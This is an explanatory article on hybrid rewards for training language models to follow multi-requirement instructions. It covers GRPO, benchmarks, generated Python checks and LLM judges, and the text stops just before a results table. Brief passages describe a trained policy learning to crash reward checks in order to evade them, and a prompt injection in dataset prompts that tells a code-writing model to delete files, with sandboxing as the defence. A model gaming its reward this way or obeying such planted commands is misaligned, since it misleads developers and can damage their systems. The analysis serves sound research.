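# Hybrid Rewards for Instruction Following: Generated Code Checks Combined with Language-Model Judges

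## Instructions with several requirements, and rewards for following them

A hybrid reward is a training signal for language models that combines the verdicts of short programs with the verdicts of a second language model. Developers use such rewards to teach models to follow instructions, in particular instructions that carry several requirements at once, such as this one:

> Write a cover letter for a nurse returning to work. Use at most 150 words, mention Rotterdam exactly twice, use no bullet points, keep a warm tone, and explain why the career break is an asset.

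The task is to write a cover letter that meets five requirements. A program can check three of them from the text alone by counting the words, counting the occurrences of "Rotterdam" and looking for lines that begin with a bullet. These are checkable requirements, and a program that returns pass or fail for one of them is a code check. The other two, the warm tone and the case for the career break, are open-ended requirements, because deciding whether a letter meets them requires understanding its meaning. A person can do that, and so can a judge, with some error. A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to decide whether, or how well, a response meets a requirement.

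Different papers call a requirement a constraint, a criterion, a checklist item or a rubric item. Many call checkable requirements "hard" and open-ended ones "soft", referring to how a requirement is verified, not how difficult it is to satisfy.

### How a reward changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A grader gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The reward is the only part of the grader's assessment that affects the policy, so a requirement that doesn't change the reward has no direct effect on training.

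One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced to train a mathematics model. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate how good a response the policy can be expected to write. GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with the others in its group. If the policy writes G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

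A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (word or word fragment) of the response receives this same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more probable in future and a negative value makes them less probable. Two further terms keep the change small: a clip that limits the gain from moving a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

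Suppose the policy writes four cover letters, and the reward is simply the share of the five requirements that a letter meets.

| Letter | Checkable requirements met | Open-ended requirements met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 (it runs to 160 words) | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.4 | −1.34 |

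The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Letter B breaks the word limit, but training still reinforces it because its reward is above the group average. If the other three letters had been flawless, letter B would have had a negative advantage with the same reward.

The size of the advantages also depends on the implementation. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size, the diversity of the rewards and the convention for computing the standard deviation among the factors affecting the estimate. In the example, dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four shrinks the advantages of letters A and B to 1.16 and 0.39. Real groups are larger, and Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question.

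When every response in a group has the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Instructions with many requirements are prone to this problem. If a letter earns a reward only when it meets every requirement, a policy that never writes such a letter gets no signal.

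*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a method that needs no sampling during training. Developers assemble pairs of responses beforehand, with one in each pair marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Code checks and judges can supply the marks, so letters A and C could form such a pair.

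### What code alone and a judge alone leave out

If the reward for the same four letters is the share of the three code checks that each one passes, letters A and C tie at the top with an advantage of +0.90. Letter B, which is warm and persuasive but ten words too long, falls to −0.30. Training would push the policy towards letters like C, which is cold in tone and omits the career break. If the reward instead covers only the two open-ended requirements, letters A and B tie at +0.90 and the word limit no longer affects training.

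Code checks alone are too narrow a reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) points out that a reward based only on verifiable answers can teach correctness and adherence to a format but ignores qualities such as topicality and style. Sometimes models trained this way handle the neglected part of a request worse. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models prioritized the recipe over the constraint, while models that the researchers had trained on code checks tended to prioritize the constraint. The researchers regard this as over-optimization and suggest adding a second reward signal that reflects general preferences about responses.

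A judge can grade all five requirements, but it is imprecise on some of them because language models are poor at counting. The *Checklists* paper gives the example of deciding whether a response contains the letter R at least three times. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested code and judges on pairs of responses, where the grader had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. Code did better when the worse response broke a checkable requirement, and a judge did better when that response broke an open-ended one. The judge was particularly weak on length and keywords, the properties that separate a 150-word letter from a 160-word one, or two mentions of Rotterdam from three.

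### From code-checked tests to hybrid rewards

Code checks were first used in this field to test models. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid the expense of human raters and the possible bias of an evaluator model. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains only requirements that a simple deterministic program can verify, so it excludes requests like "write with a funny tone". That same autumn, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, graded some instructions with rules and used GPT-4 to judge the open-ended ones. Tests were thus using mixed grading in 2023, well before the hybrid rewards of 2025.

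The next step was to automate the checks. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented AutoIF, in which a language model writes the instructions, the code that checks them and the tests of that code. AutoIF uses the passes and failures to select examples for imitation and pairs for DPO, and it discards any instruction that code cannot verify. The paper still reports gains of over five percent on FollowBench, which contains many open-ended requirements, and concludes that training on checkable requirements also helps with others. This is evidence for code-only training, but the benefit is indirect, and a code-only reward cannot correct a policy whose letters become cold in tone.

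*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, used the code check itself as the reward, an approach it calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A response earns 10 if it passes and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training used the PPO algorithm. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems. The other 14,973 combined ordinary instructions with constraints from IFEval's list, each paired with a function that checks it. IFEval scores rose only slightly, from 81.1 to 82.4 percent for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 82.6 to 83.2 percent for the one with 70 billion. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8 percent, but the resulting models tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

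The Tülu team also tried adding the score of a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, to the verifiable reward. They advise against it because the combination gave noisier results and lower scores. This is limited evidence against hybrid rewards in general, because the experiment used grade-school mathematics, where a match with the correct answer already measures what matters most. In the cover letter, the code checks cannot test two of the five requirements, so a second signal can add information.

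Two papers combined code checks with language-model judges in mid-2025. In June, Peng and colleagues published VerIF, a method that checks some requirements with code and open-ended ones with a judge, and trains with GRPO. A code-only reward can miss most of the requirements in their training set, which has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements each. About 78 percent of those requirements are open-ended, if only length, format and keyword requirements count as checkable by code. The *Checklists* paper followed in July with reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which turns each instruction into yes-or-no questions, scores responses with a judge and, where possible, a program, and uses the scores to choose pairs for DPO. Both papers report that their trained models follow instructions better than the models they started from.

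### What the benchmarks measure

IFEval consists of 541 prompts built from 25 types of checkable requirement, and a program grades every response. The types include word limits, keyword counts and numbers of bullet points, so IFEval could test requirements similar to the letter's three checkable ones, but nothing like the other two. It has also become less useful as a test. Pyatkin and colleagues observe that by 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent, and attribute this largely to overfitting on a small, familiar set of constraints. Tülu 3's training prompts, for example, drew on that set.

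Two benchmarks from 2025 share the name IFBench. IFBench (Pyatkin), a response to the overfitting, tests how well models follow instructions. It adds 58 new constraints to 300 previously unreleased prompts, and code again grades the responses. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. At publication, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. IFBench (Peng), from an earlier paper by Peng and colleagues on reward systems, tests the rewards used to grade responses. Each item contains an instruction and two responses, and the reward must pick the response that follows the instruction better. The requirements cover length, format, keywords, style and content.

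RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, also tests graders. Most of its items contain one good response and three worse ones, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the good one highest. Besides instruction following, the benchmark covers subjects such as mathematics and safety.

FollowBench tests models on 820 instructions that grow by one constraint at a time, from one to five, in categories such as content, situation, style and format. When GPT-4 grades a response, its prompt shows how the instruction grew, which helps it identify each constraint. Adding constraints one by one shows when a model starts to fail. In 2023, GPT-4 satisfied only about three constraints in succession. CFBench, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), also covers a wide range of constraint types and uses a language model to grade responses. The judge's errors affect the scores on both benchmarks.

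### Strict and loose, per prompt and per instruction

A single set of responses can produce four different IFEval scores. Strict scoring runs the code check on the response exactly as the model wrote it, which produces some false negatives (responses that meet the requirement but fail the check). In Zhou and colleagues' example, an email must end with a given postscript, and a model that puts the postscript in bold fails an exact comparison because the bolding adds asterisks. Loose scoring therefore passes a response if any of eight versions passes the check: the original, and every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line.

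This tolerance causes false positives, in which a response passes even though it violates the requirement. A 156-word cover letter with a ten-word closing line passes a loose check of the 150-word limit, because the check can discard that line. The check can miss a third mention of Rotterdam in the last line for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

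Scores also differ in what they count. A per-prompt score ("prompt-level" in the papers) counts a response as a success only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. A per-instruction score ("instruction-level") counts each requirement separately, with "instruction" meaning a single requirement. Letter B, which passes two of its three code checks, adds nothing to the per-prompt score and two successes out of three to the per-instruction score. FollowBench calls these the hard satisfaction rate and the soft satisfaction rate, but "hard" and "soft" do not refer to the type of requirement.

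The gap between per-instruction and per-prompt scores widens as the number of requirements grows. A model that met each requirement 90 percent of the time, independently, would satisfy all three checkable requirements of the letter in 73 percent of attempts and all five requirements in 59 percent. In Zhou and colleagues' results, GPT-4 scored 76.9 percent per prompt and 83.6 percent per instruction under strict scoring, and 79.3 and 85.4 percent under loose scoring. The choice among these four scores can change the reported result by more than eight points, several times the gain that Tülu 3 obtained from its code-only reward.

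These conventions remain in use. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centric models, gives scores for both units of counting under both settings. It adds a rule that a response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent, or excessively repetitive, regardless of how many explicit requirements it meets.

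## Splitting an instruction and writing code checks

Grading the cover letter requires splitting the request into separate requirements, each with its own checker. Training sets contain tens of thousands of instructions, so developers leave most of this work to language models. Mistakes at this stage persist through training. If the list omits the career break, the judge never checks for it, and if the word-limit program has a counting error, it applies that error to every cover letter the policy writes.

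### Obtaining the list

Developers can avoid guessing at a user's requirements by adding the requirements themselves. Peng and colleagues did this for VerInstruct, the training set for VerIF, using constraint back-translation, which derives requirements that an existing response already meets. They sampled 25,000 instruction-response pairs from four public datasets and gave each pair to the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their prompt lists ten dimensions, including writing style, forbidden words, number of paragraphs, a fixed first or last sentence, and the symbols that mark list items. For each dimension, the model writes a requirement as one sentence of 10 to 20 words, or "NULL" if the response offers no basis for one.

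Suppose a dataset pairs the request "Write a cover letter for a nurse returning to work" with a warm letter of 143 words that names Rotterdam twice. Back-translation could turn this pair into the longer request with five requirements. Language models often get length constraints wrong, so the researchers used Python scripts to derive those from the measured length of the response. Scripts also produced the keyword requirements and some of the format requirements. The researchers then combined the requirements with the original instruction and dropped every instruction with fewer than two requirements, which left about 22,000 instructions.

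If the model and the scripts describe the response correctly, that response meets all the requirements at once. A model that invents requirements freely might combine incompatible ones, such as a haiku of at least 300 words. Peng and colleagues chose back-translation because it produces few such unrealistic cases. They also didn't need to generate or filter good responses, since reinforcement learning needs only the instruction and its checkers. The drawback is that the requirements come from what a response happened to contain, which may differ from what people ask for.

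When a user has already written the request, its requirements have to be extracted instead. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two extraction methods for RLCF. Under either method, a response should count as acceptable exactly when the answer to every question on the checklist is yes. The checklists are meant to be comprehensive, follow naturally from the instruction and allow objective answers. Each item should also be atomic, meaning that it covers a single aspect of quality. "Is the letter warm, and does it explain the career break?" isn't atomic, because a judge has no clear answer for a letter that does only one of the two.

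In direct extraction, a language model reads the instruction and writes the checklist. The model may just restate the instruction, turning "keep a warm tone" into "Is the tone warm?", which gives the judge no new information. Candidate-based extraction starts with responses of varying quality, which the researchers generated with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then lists the ways a response could fail, turns them into checklist items and gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. For example, after reading a weak letter that apologizes for the career break, it might add the item "Does the letter present the break without apology?" The researchers applied this method to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI models.

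To compare the methods, they generated checklists for InFoBench, a benchmark of 500 instructions with detailed and often open-ended constraints. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand and used GPT-4o to rate those for all 500.

| Checklists and rater | Preferred overall (%) | Atomicity | Comprehensiveness | Objectiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, rated by hand | 38.0 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 88.5 | 94.9 |
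| Candidate-based, rated by hand | 56.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 |
| Direct, rated by GPT-4o | 40.6 | 98.6 | 69.2 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | 51.2 | 99.0 | 64.8 | 89.7 | 85.1 |

Both sets of ratings favour the candidate-based checklists overall, but they differ on individual criteria. These checklists score eight points higher on comprehensiveness in the manual ratings and more than four points lower in GPT-4o's. The manual ratings also show a 22-point gap in atomicity, where GPT-4o found almost none. The researchers attribute differences in the absolute scores to the different subsets of instructions, but this doesn't explain why the order reverses on comprehensiveness.

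The effect on training is more informative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLCF twice, once with each kind of checklist.

| Model | IFEval, per prompt, strict | IFEval, per prompt, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench, hard satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLCF | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| RLCF, direct | 69.5 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| RLCF, candidate-based | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

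The two methods perform equally well on InFoBench. On IFEval, direct extraction lowered the model's score by three points under strict scoring, while candidate-based extraction left it level. The researchers report moderate variance in their models' IFEval scores, so small differences there mean little. They offer two explanations for the candidate-based method's advantage. Its items may be better, or the model may learn little from items that restate the prompt because it has already been trained extensively to follow instructions.

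Besides the extracted items, every RLCF checklist includes one on whether the response addresses the request without off-topic material and suits the context. This item carries the full weight of 100. The researchers added it after some early models wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

Peng and colleagues used an extraction prompt for a related purpose, preparing data to train a smaller judge. Their prompt has no such item, and it limits the list to explicitly stated constraints, excluding the task itself. For the example request, it would produce five requirements, none of which is that the response be a cover letter, so a warm diary entry could meet all five.

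Candidate-based extraction needs sample responses for every instruction. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, work from the instruction alone and fix all criteria before the policy writes anything. GPT-5 produces a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the judge. To make up for the lack of sample failures, they prompt it for criteria that still distinguish between responses when all of them are broadly acceptable. The smaller open model Qwen3-30B-A3B extracts the checkable requirements without using the rubric, so a word limit can end up in both lists.

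### Choosing between code and the judge

VerIF uses a fixed rule that sends length, format and keyword requirements to code and everything else to the judge. This is simple and predictable, but a requirement's category is only a rough guide to whether a program can verify it. "Use no bullet points" and "arrange the answer as a hierarchy of main and subordinate points" are both format requirements, but only the first is easy to test with code.

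Peng and colleagues classify format inconsistently. In their description of the method, they check it with code, but in their dataset statistics they count it as open-ended because Python cannot easily verify some format requirements, such as a hierarchical structure. The 78 percent of requirements they count as open-ended therefore include format, and the 22.3 percent they count as checkable cover only length and keywords.

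When the researchers extracted requirements from existing instructions, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct classify each one. Requirements that simple lexical rules can decide, such as word counts, sentence counts and keywords, are checked with code. Those that depend on meaning, which in the classification prompt include style, tone, language, genre and structure, need a language model. Meaningless items get a third label.

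RLCF lets the model that writes the code decide which requirements to check with code. The prompt limits programs to checking syntax and format, forbids approximation, and tells the model to write code only when it is certain that the program will test the requirement exactly. Otherwise, the model should defer to a "human collaborator", described as reliable and cheap. The prompt recommends deferring 95 percent of the time. The collaborator is invented to encourage deferral, and the judge scores the deferred requirements.

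One example in the prompt is a request for a history course with two mid-term exams and a final exam. The correct answer is to defer, because a course plan can describe these exams in many ways. A program that searched for "two mid-term exams" would reject a plan that schedules a "midterm" in week 5 and another in week 10.

Weng and colleagues restrict the forms that a checkable requirement can take. Their extraction prompt allows eleven types:

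- total counts of words, paragraphs or sentences
- required or forbidden keywords
- the language of the response
- fixed openings or endings
- list format, output format and punctuation

The extractor copies the original wording as closely as possible and returns an empty result if nothing fits. For the cover letter, it should return the word limit, the requirement to mention Rotterdam twice and the ban on bullet points.

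The exclusions in this prompt are meant to prevent several easy mistakes. The extractor must skip "at least 200 words in the main body" because a program would first have to work out where the main body begins and ends. It must also skip vague wishes such as "as short as possible" and grammatical rules such as a ban on the passive voice. It must not turn a topic into a required keyword either. A request to discuss the relationship between a subject and climate policy doesn't require the answer to include the subject's exact name.

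Weng and colleagues applied their extraction procedure to about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct and obtained 8,887 checkable requirements, or 1.78 per prompt. That is roughly 29 percent of the dataset's average of 6.2 requirements per prompt, somewhat above the 22.3 percent that Peng and colleagues count as length or keywords. Of the checkable requirements, 31 percent ask for a given text to be included, 22 percent set a paragraph count, 18 percent fix the opening, and only 7 percent set a word count. The tally's labels differ from the types in the published prompt, and it treats language as unsupported, so the figures may come from a slightly different procedure.

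The rules differ on whether code or a judge should check the language of a response. Peng and colleagues' classification prompt assigns "Write in Spanish" to the judge, while Weng and colleagues' extraction prompt assigns it to code. In one of RLCF's published examples, a program and the judge both scored it. A program can recognize an alphabet or a list of common words, but that is only indirect evidence of the language.

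In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use ready-made verifiers instead of generated code. They train a model to answer questions about images and evaluate it on mathematics problems with figures, general visual questions, counting, and reading documents and charts. Several language models propose scoring criteria for each question, then a separate step merges them. Each criterion either carries a tag for a verifier or goes to a judge. The verifiers handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image. The model that drafts the criteria sees only the tags that suit the task.

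To apply a verifier, a language model first extracts a value from the response, and a fixed function then compares it with the correct value. This extractor isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting one from the response. Yu and colleagues also forbid having the extractor decide whether a complex statement is true and the verifier check only for the word "true", because the result would look like an exact test but depend on the model's judgment.

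The same division of labour would suit some requirements in text. If the cover letter had to give 1 March as the starting date, a search for "1 March" would miss "March 1st", but a model could extract the date and a program could then compare it with the required one. The comparison would be exact, but its result could still be wrong if the model extracted the wrong date.

None of these papers compares its assignment rule directly with the others, so the evidence doesn't show which works best. All four rules choose between code and a judge before scoring begins, but a judge can also decide during scoring when to run code.

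### Three checks in Python

The code for a single requirement is usually short. Peng and colleagues ask for a self-contained function that takes the response and returns true or false, and their prompt includes three examples of one or two lines each. In the same style, the checks for the cover letter could look like this:

```python
import re

def at_most_150_words(response):
    return len(response.split()) <= 150

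def rotterdam_twice(response):
    return len(re.findall(r"\bRotterdam\b", response)) == 2

def no_bullets(response):
    return re.search(r"^\s*[-*•]\s", response, re.MULTILINE) is None
```

The first function splits the text at spaces and line breaks and counts the pieces. The second counts occurrences of "Rotterdam", where `\b` stands for the edge of a word. The third looks for a line that starts with a hyphen, an asterisk or a bullet, followed by a space. All three run without errors and give the right answer for most letters.

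The word limit is difficult to check because Python has no built-in definition of a word. The table below compares the `split()` method with two common alternatives. One is the pattern in a sample function by Weng and colleagues, which counts runs of unaccented letters and allows hyphens and straight apostrophes inside them. The other is `\w+`, which counts runs of letters, digits and underscores.

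| Text in the letter | `split()` | Pattern from Weng and colleagues | `\w+` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `part-time nurse` | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| `I’m ready` (curly apostrophe) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `## Cover letter` | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| `a break – an asset` | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| `a break—an asset` | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `12 years` | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The hash signs in the third row are Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, bold type and lists. `split()` counts a heading marker as a word, and does the same with a dash that has a space on either side. Near the limit, punctuation can therefore change the result. If a letter of 148 words has three dashes with spaces around them, `split()` counts 151 words and the letter fails, a false negative. A letter of 152 words with three unspaced dashes passes because `split()` counts only 149, a false positive.

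Hyphenated words are a different problem, because people disagree about whether "part-time" is one word or two. Both counts are defensible, and the request doesn't specify which to use.

The Rotterdam check counts "Rotterdam's" as a mention, as most readers would, because the apostrophe ends the word. A simpler check, `response.split().count("Rotterdam")`, would miss it, along with "Rotterdam" before a comma or a full stop, because `split()` splits only at whitespace. The version with `\b` still misses "ROTTERDAM" in a capitalized letterhead. It also misses `_Rotterdam_`, the Markdown form for italics, because Python treats the underscore as part of a word.

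One example in Peng and colleagues' prompt counts occurrences of "huge" while ignoring capitalization and word boundaries, so it also counts "hugely". A similar check for "Rotterdam" would find the name in both the letterhead and the italics, but it would also count "Rotterdammers".

The bullet check misses bullets that use a symbol outside its pattern. If the letter lists the nurse's experience on lines that start with an en dash ("–") instead of a hyphen, the letter passes. Adding the en dash to the pattern would fix this case, but the check would then reject a letter signed "– Anna", just as it already rejects one signed "- Anna". Numbered lists also pass, although some users would object to them too.

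### Testing the checks

Peng and colleagues inspected the generated programs for VerInstruct by hand and report nearly no errors, which they attribute to the programs' simplicity. They don't give a count. Manual inspection can catch a wrong number or a reversed comparison, but the cases above are harder to notice because each line of code looks reasonable. An inspector who reads `len(response.split()) <= 150` will probably approve it, since the problem with dashes appears only when the function runs on a letter that contains them.

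AutoIF, the method by Dong and colleagues, makes the language model test its own code. Each test case is a short sample response paired with the result that a correct function should return. Running the functions on the test cases reveals disagreements. According to the *Checklists* paper, AutoIF removes low-quality programs using both the test cases and filters based on language models.

The cover letter can illustrate how such cross-checking works. Suppose the model has written two functions for the Rotterdam requirement, one with `split().count` and one with `\b`, along with three test cases:

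1. "Rotterdam raised me and Rotterdam trained me." (should pass)
2. "I trained in Rotterdam and know Rotterdam's hospitals." (should pass)
3. "I trained in Rotterdam." (should fail)

The function with `\b` gives the expected result each time. The function with `split().count` finds only one mention in the possessive example and wrongly fails it, so a filter can remove that function.

The tests can be wrong too. A language model asked for a letter that exceeds a 150-word limit may write 140 words and still label it a violation, because it counts poorly. A correct function then disagrees with the test, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. When there are several functions and tests, one that conflicts with most of the others is more likely to be wrong. This doesn't help when the functions and tests share the same misreading. If the model always treats "Rotterdam's" as a different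 word from "Rotterdam", the worse function will pass the tests and the better one will be removed.

RLCF has no test cases and no filter. A single prompt has the model decide whether to write code and then write it, which the researchers describe as much simpler than AutoIF. Its protection against bad programs is the instruction to write code only when certain, so the quality of the checks depends on how well the model judges its own certainty.

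Weng and colleagues run each new function once on a sample prompt and response. If the function doesn't compile, raises an error or exceeds a time limit, the model rewrites it up to three times, and they discard it if it still fails. This trial tests only whether the code runs. A function that always returned true would pass, although it would fail any AutoIF test case whose correct result is false.

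### Running the checks during training

In training, the checks run on large numbers of responses that nobody has read, and unusual responses can make a check crash or hang. A function that converts the text after "Salary:" into a number will raise an error if the response says "negotiable". Some search patterns, such as `^(\w+\s?)*$`, can take exponentially longer as the text grows, because the program tries every way of dividing the letters into groups before it reports that the text doesn't match. A timeout stops such a check after a set period.

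Developers must then decide how a check that doesn't finish running affects the reward. Weng and colleagues retry the program and, if it still doesn't finish, treat the requirement as violated. RLCF includes a program's result only if the program processes the response successfully, so after a crash only the judge's score would count. Treating a failed run as a violation creates false negatives when the program is at fault. Ignoring the failed run avoids these, but the model being trained could learn to evade the check by writing responses that crash it. If no working check remains for a prompt, Weng and colleagues leave out the code component and calculate the reward from the judge's scores.

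Generated code is also a security risk because it is based on prompts that strangers wrote. A prompt in a public dataset could contain instructions to the code-writing model, such as a command to delete files. Weng and colleagues reduce the risk of this attack, known as prompt injection, by giving the model only the list of extracted requirements, never the full prompt. Some risk remains because the list quotes the prompt wherever possible, so a malicious phrase could be copied into it as a keyword. The researchers therefore recommend running the checks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with restricted permissions, timeouts and audits.

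### Correct code for the wrong test

A check can do exactly what its code specifies and still test something other than the requirement. One sample function in Weng and colleagues' prompt checks whether a response is "written in English". It rejects any text containing Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Cyrillic or Arabic characters, then requires at least 20 Latin letters and two occurrences of common words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in". The Dutch sentence "Ik werk graag in Rotterdam, en zorg is mijn vak" ("I like working in Rotterdam, and care is my profession") passes, because "in" and "is" are also Dutch words. An English letter that names one former employer in Chinese characters fails.

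The same prompt includes a function that checks the requirement to use numbered steps by looking for a line that begins with a number and a full stop. One such line is enough, so an answer with a single numbered line followed by ten unnumbered paragraphs would pass.

The RLCF prompt bans approximation, but it contains a debatable example. The example function answers the question "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?" by checking for characters from the Arabic script. Persian and Urdu also use that script, so a text in Persian passes. The check is exact if "Arabic" means the script but only approximate if it means the language, and the question could mean either.

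The cover letter has a similar ambiguity. The word-count check covers the whole response, including any address, date and greeting, while the user may have meant the body alone. A letter with a body of 140 words and 20 words of addresses could fail unfairly. The Rotterdam check has the same problem if the hospital's address contains the name of the city. Peng and colleagues try to prevent such errors at the extraction stage by prompting the model to state whether a limit applies to the entire text or a particular section, but the model can only guess when the user hasn't specified this.

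Trial runs and timeouts can't detect these faults, because the programs run without errors. Test cases can catch them if their author thinks of a Dutch letter or a letterhead, and so can a judge that scores the same requirement. In an example from the *Checklists* paper, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. For the item "Is the generated text in Spanish?", the program gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string that mixed Spanish words with Chinese characters and stray symbols. The judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the mixed string 0. RLCF averages the program's score with the judge's, so the mixed string would still earn 50 of 100 points on this item.

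## How a language-model judge scores the open-ended requirements

The training software scores a letter's warm tone and its case for the career break by filling in a prompt template, sending it to the judge and converting the reply into a number. Methods differ in how many requirements each prompt contains, what kind of answer the judge must give and how many times the software queries the judge.

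### What the judge reads and returns

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a very short template. It contains the user's instruction, the response and one question, such as "Is the tone of the letter warm?", and tells the judge to output "yes" or "no" and nothing else. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. Their training method, Soft-RLVR, has no code checks. The judge scores every requirement, and the reward is the fraction that it approves. ("Soft" refers to this graded reward, not to open-ended requirements.)

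A judge that returns a number needs more guidance, because a question about warmth doesn't define the difference between 60 and 80. The RLCF template describes five points on a scale from 0 to 100. A response earns 75 if it is professionally acceptable but leaves room for minor improvements, 50 if it has notable flaws, and 0 if it contains a critical error relevant to the question. Each level comes with a sample answer to a request to suggest a vegan meat substitute and explain it with factual detail and humour. The 100-point sample is detailed but not funny, which shows that missing humour shouldn't lower a score for factual detail.

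The RLCF template isn't fully consistent about which qualities the judge should consider. It opens with general criteria, including whether the response satisfies the instruction, but ends with a direction to ignore qualities that the question doesn't cover. A judge that follows the opening criteria could give a letter a lower score for warmth because the letter omits the career break.

VerIF's judge, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The reward uses only the final verdict.

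### Four scoring formats

Suppose a letter is warm throughout but only hints at why the career break is an asset. The table shows plausible results under each format, with the two requirements weighted equally.

| Method | What each prompt covers | Judge's answers | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIF | Both requirements together | No | 0 |
| Soft-RLVR | One requirement | Yes, no | 0.50 |
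| Weng and colleagues | One requirement, then the whole letter | Yes, part; 7 out of 10 | 0.75 and 0.70 |
| RLCF | One requirement, sampled 25 times | Averages of 90 and 50 out of 100 | 0.70 |

Peng and colleagues had VerIF's judge check all the open-ended requirements in a single pass to save computation, since each response then needs only one call. But a response that fails one of these requirements scores the same as one that fails them all, and one misjudged requirement can reverse the verdict. Checking the requirements together is also harder for the judge. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger non-reasoning model, produced a clearly worse policy. The researchers suggest that checking every requirement in one pass takes step-by-step reasoning.

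Soft-RLVR gives the judge easier questions and allows partial credit. However, it weights every item equally, and the judge must mark each requirement as either met or violated, even if the letter only partly meets it.

Weng and colleagues let the judge answer "part", worth half a point, and average the answers using the rubric's weights. The judge then has to decide what counts as "part". In a separate prompt, the judge gives an overall score from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, because separate scores can miss how the parts of a response work together. For example, a letter might meet two requirements but read like two letters pasted together. On RewardBench 2, the two scores combined reached 84.7 percent, compared with 77.0 for the rubric alone and 80.0 for the overall score alone.

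RLCF has the finest scale, from 0 to 100, but a single score is noisy, so it takes the mean of 25 scores for each requirement. It samples them at a temperature of 1.3, which makes the judge's answers vary. If single scores for a letter's warmth have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of five independent scores has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the mean of 25 has one of 3 points. Averaging reduces only random error, so a judge that gives higher warmth scores for exclamation marks will overrate the same letters in all 25 samples.

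### One verdict or a checklist

A checklist reduces noise but gives credit to incomplete responses. Dash and colleagues analyse this trade-off by comparing checklists and single verdicts with an ideal reward, which is 1 for a response that meets every requirement and 0 for any other. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K) if the judge's errors on different items are independent. The benefit is smaller if errors tend to occur together, for instance because a pleasant style makes the judge lenient on several items.

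Partial credit has the opposite effect and makes the reward too high. A letter that meets four of the five requirements should get 0 under the ideal reward, but an error-free checklist judge gives it 0.8. Adding items to the checklist doesn't remove this excess.

For an incomplete response that meets a share Δ of its requirements, the paper proves that the checklist gives a training update at least as close to the ideal one if

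(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here p′ is the share of satisfied items that the judge approves, and q′ is the share of violated items that it rejects. When the judge gives a single verdict instead, p is the share of complete responses that it approves, and q is the share of incomplete responses that it rejects. For complete responses, it is enough that p′ is at least p.

Measuring these rates requires correct labels, so the researchers used requirements from IFEval's 25 types, which programs can check exactly. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on 56,339 prompts with such requirements. The programs supplied the labels for measuring the judge's errors but were not used to compute the Soft-RLVR reward. In the table, a "case" is a whole response when the judge gives a single verdict and one requirement when it uses a checklist.

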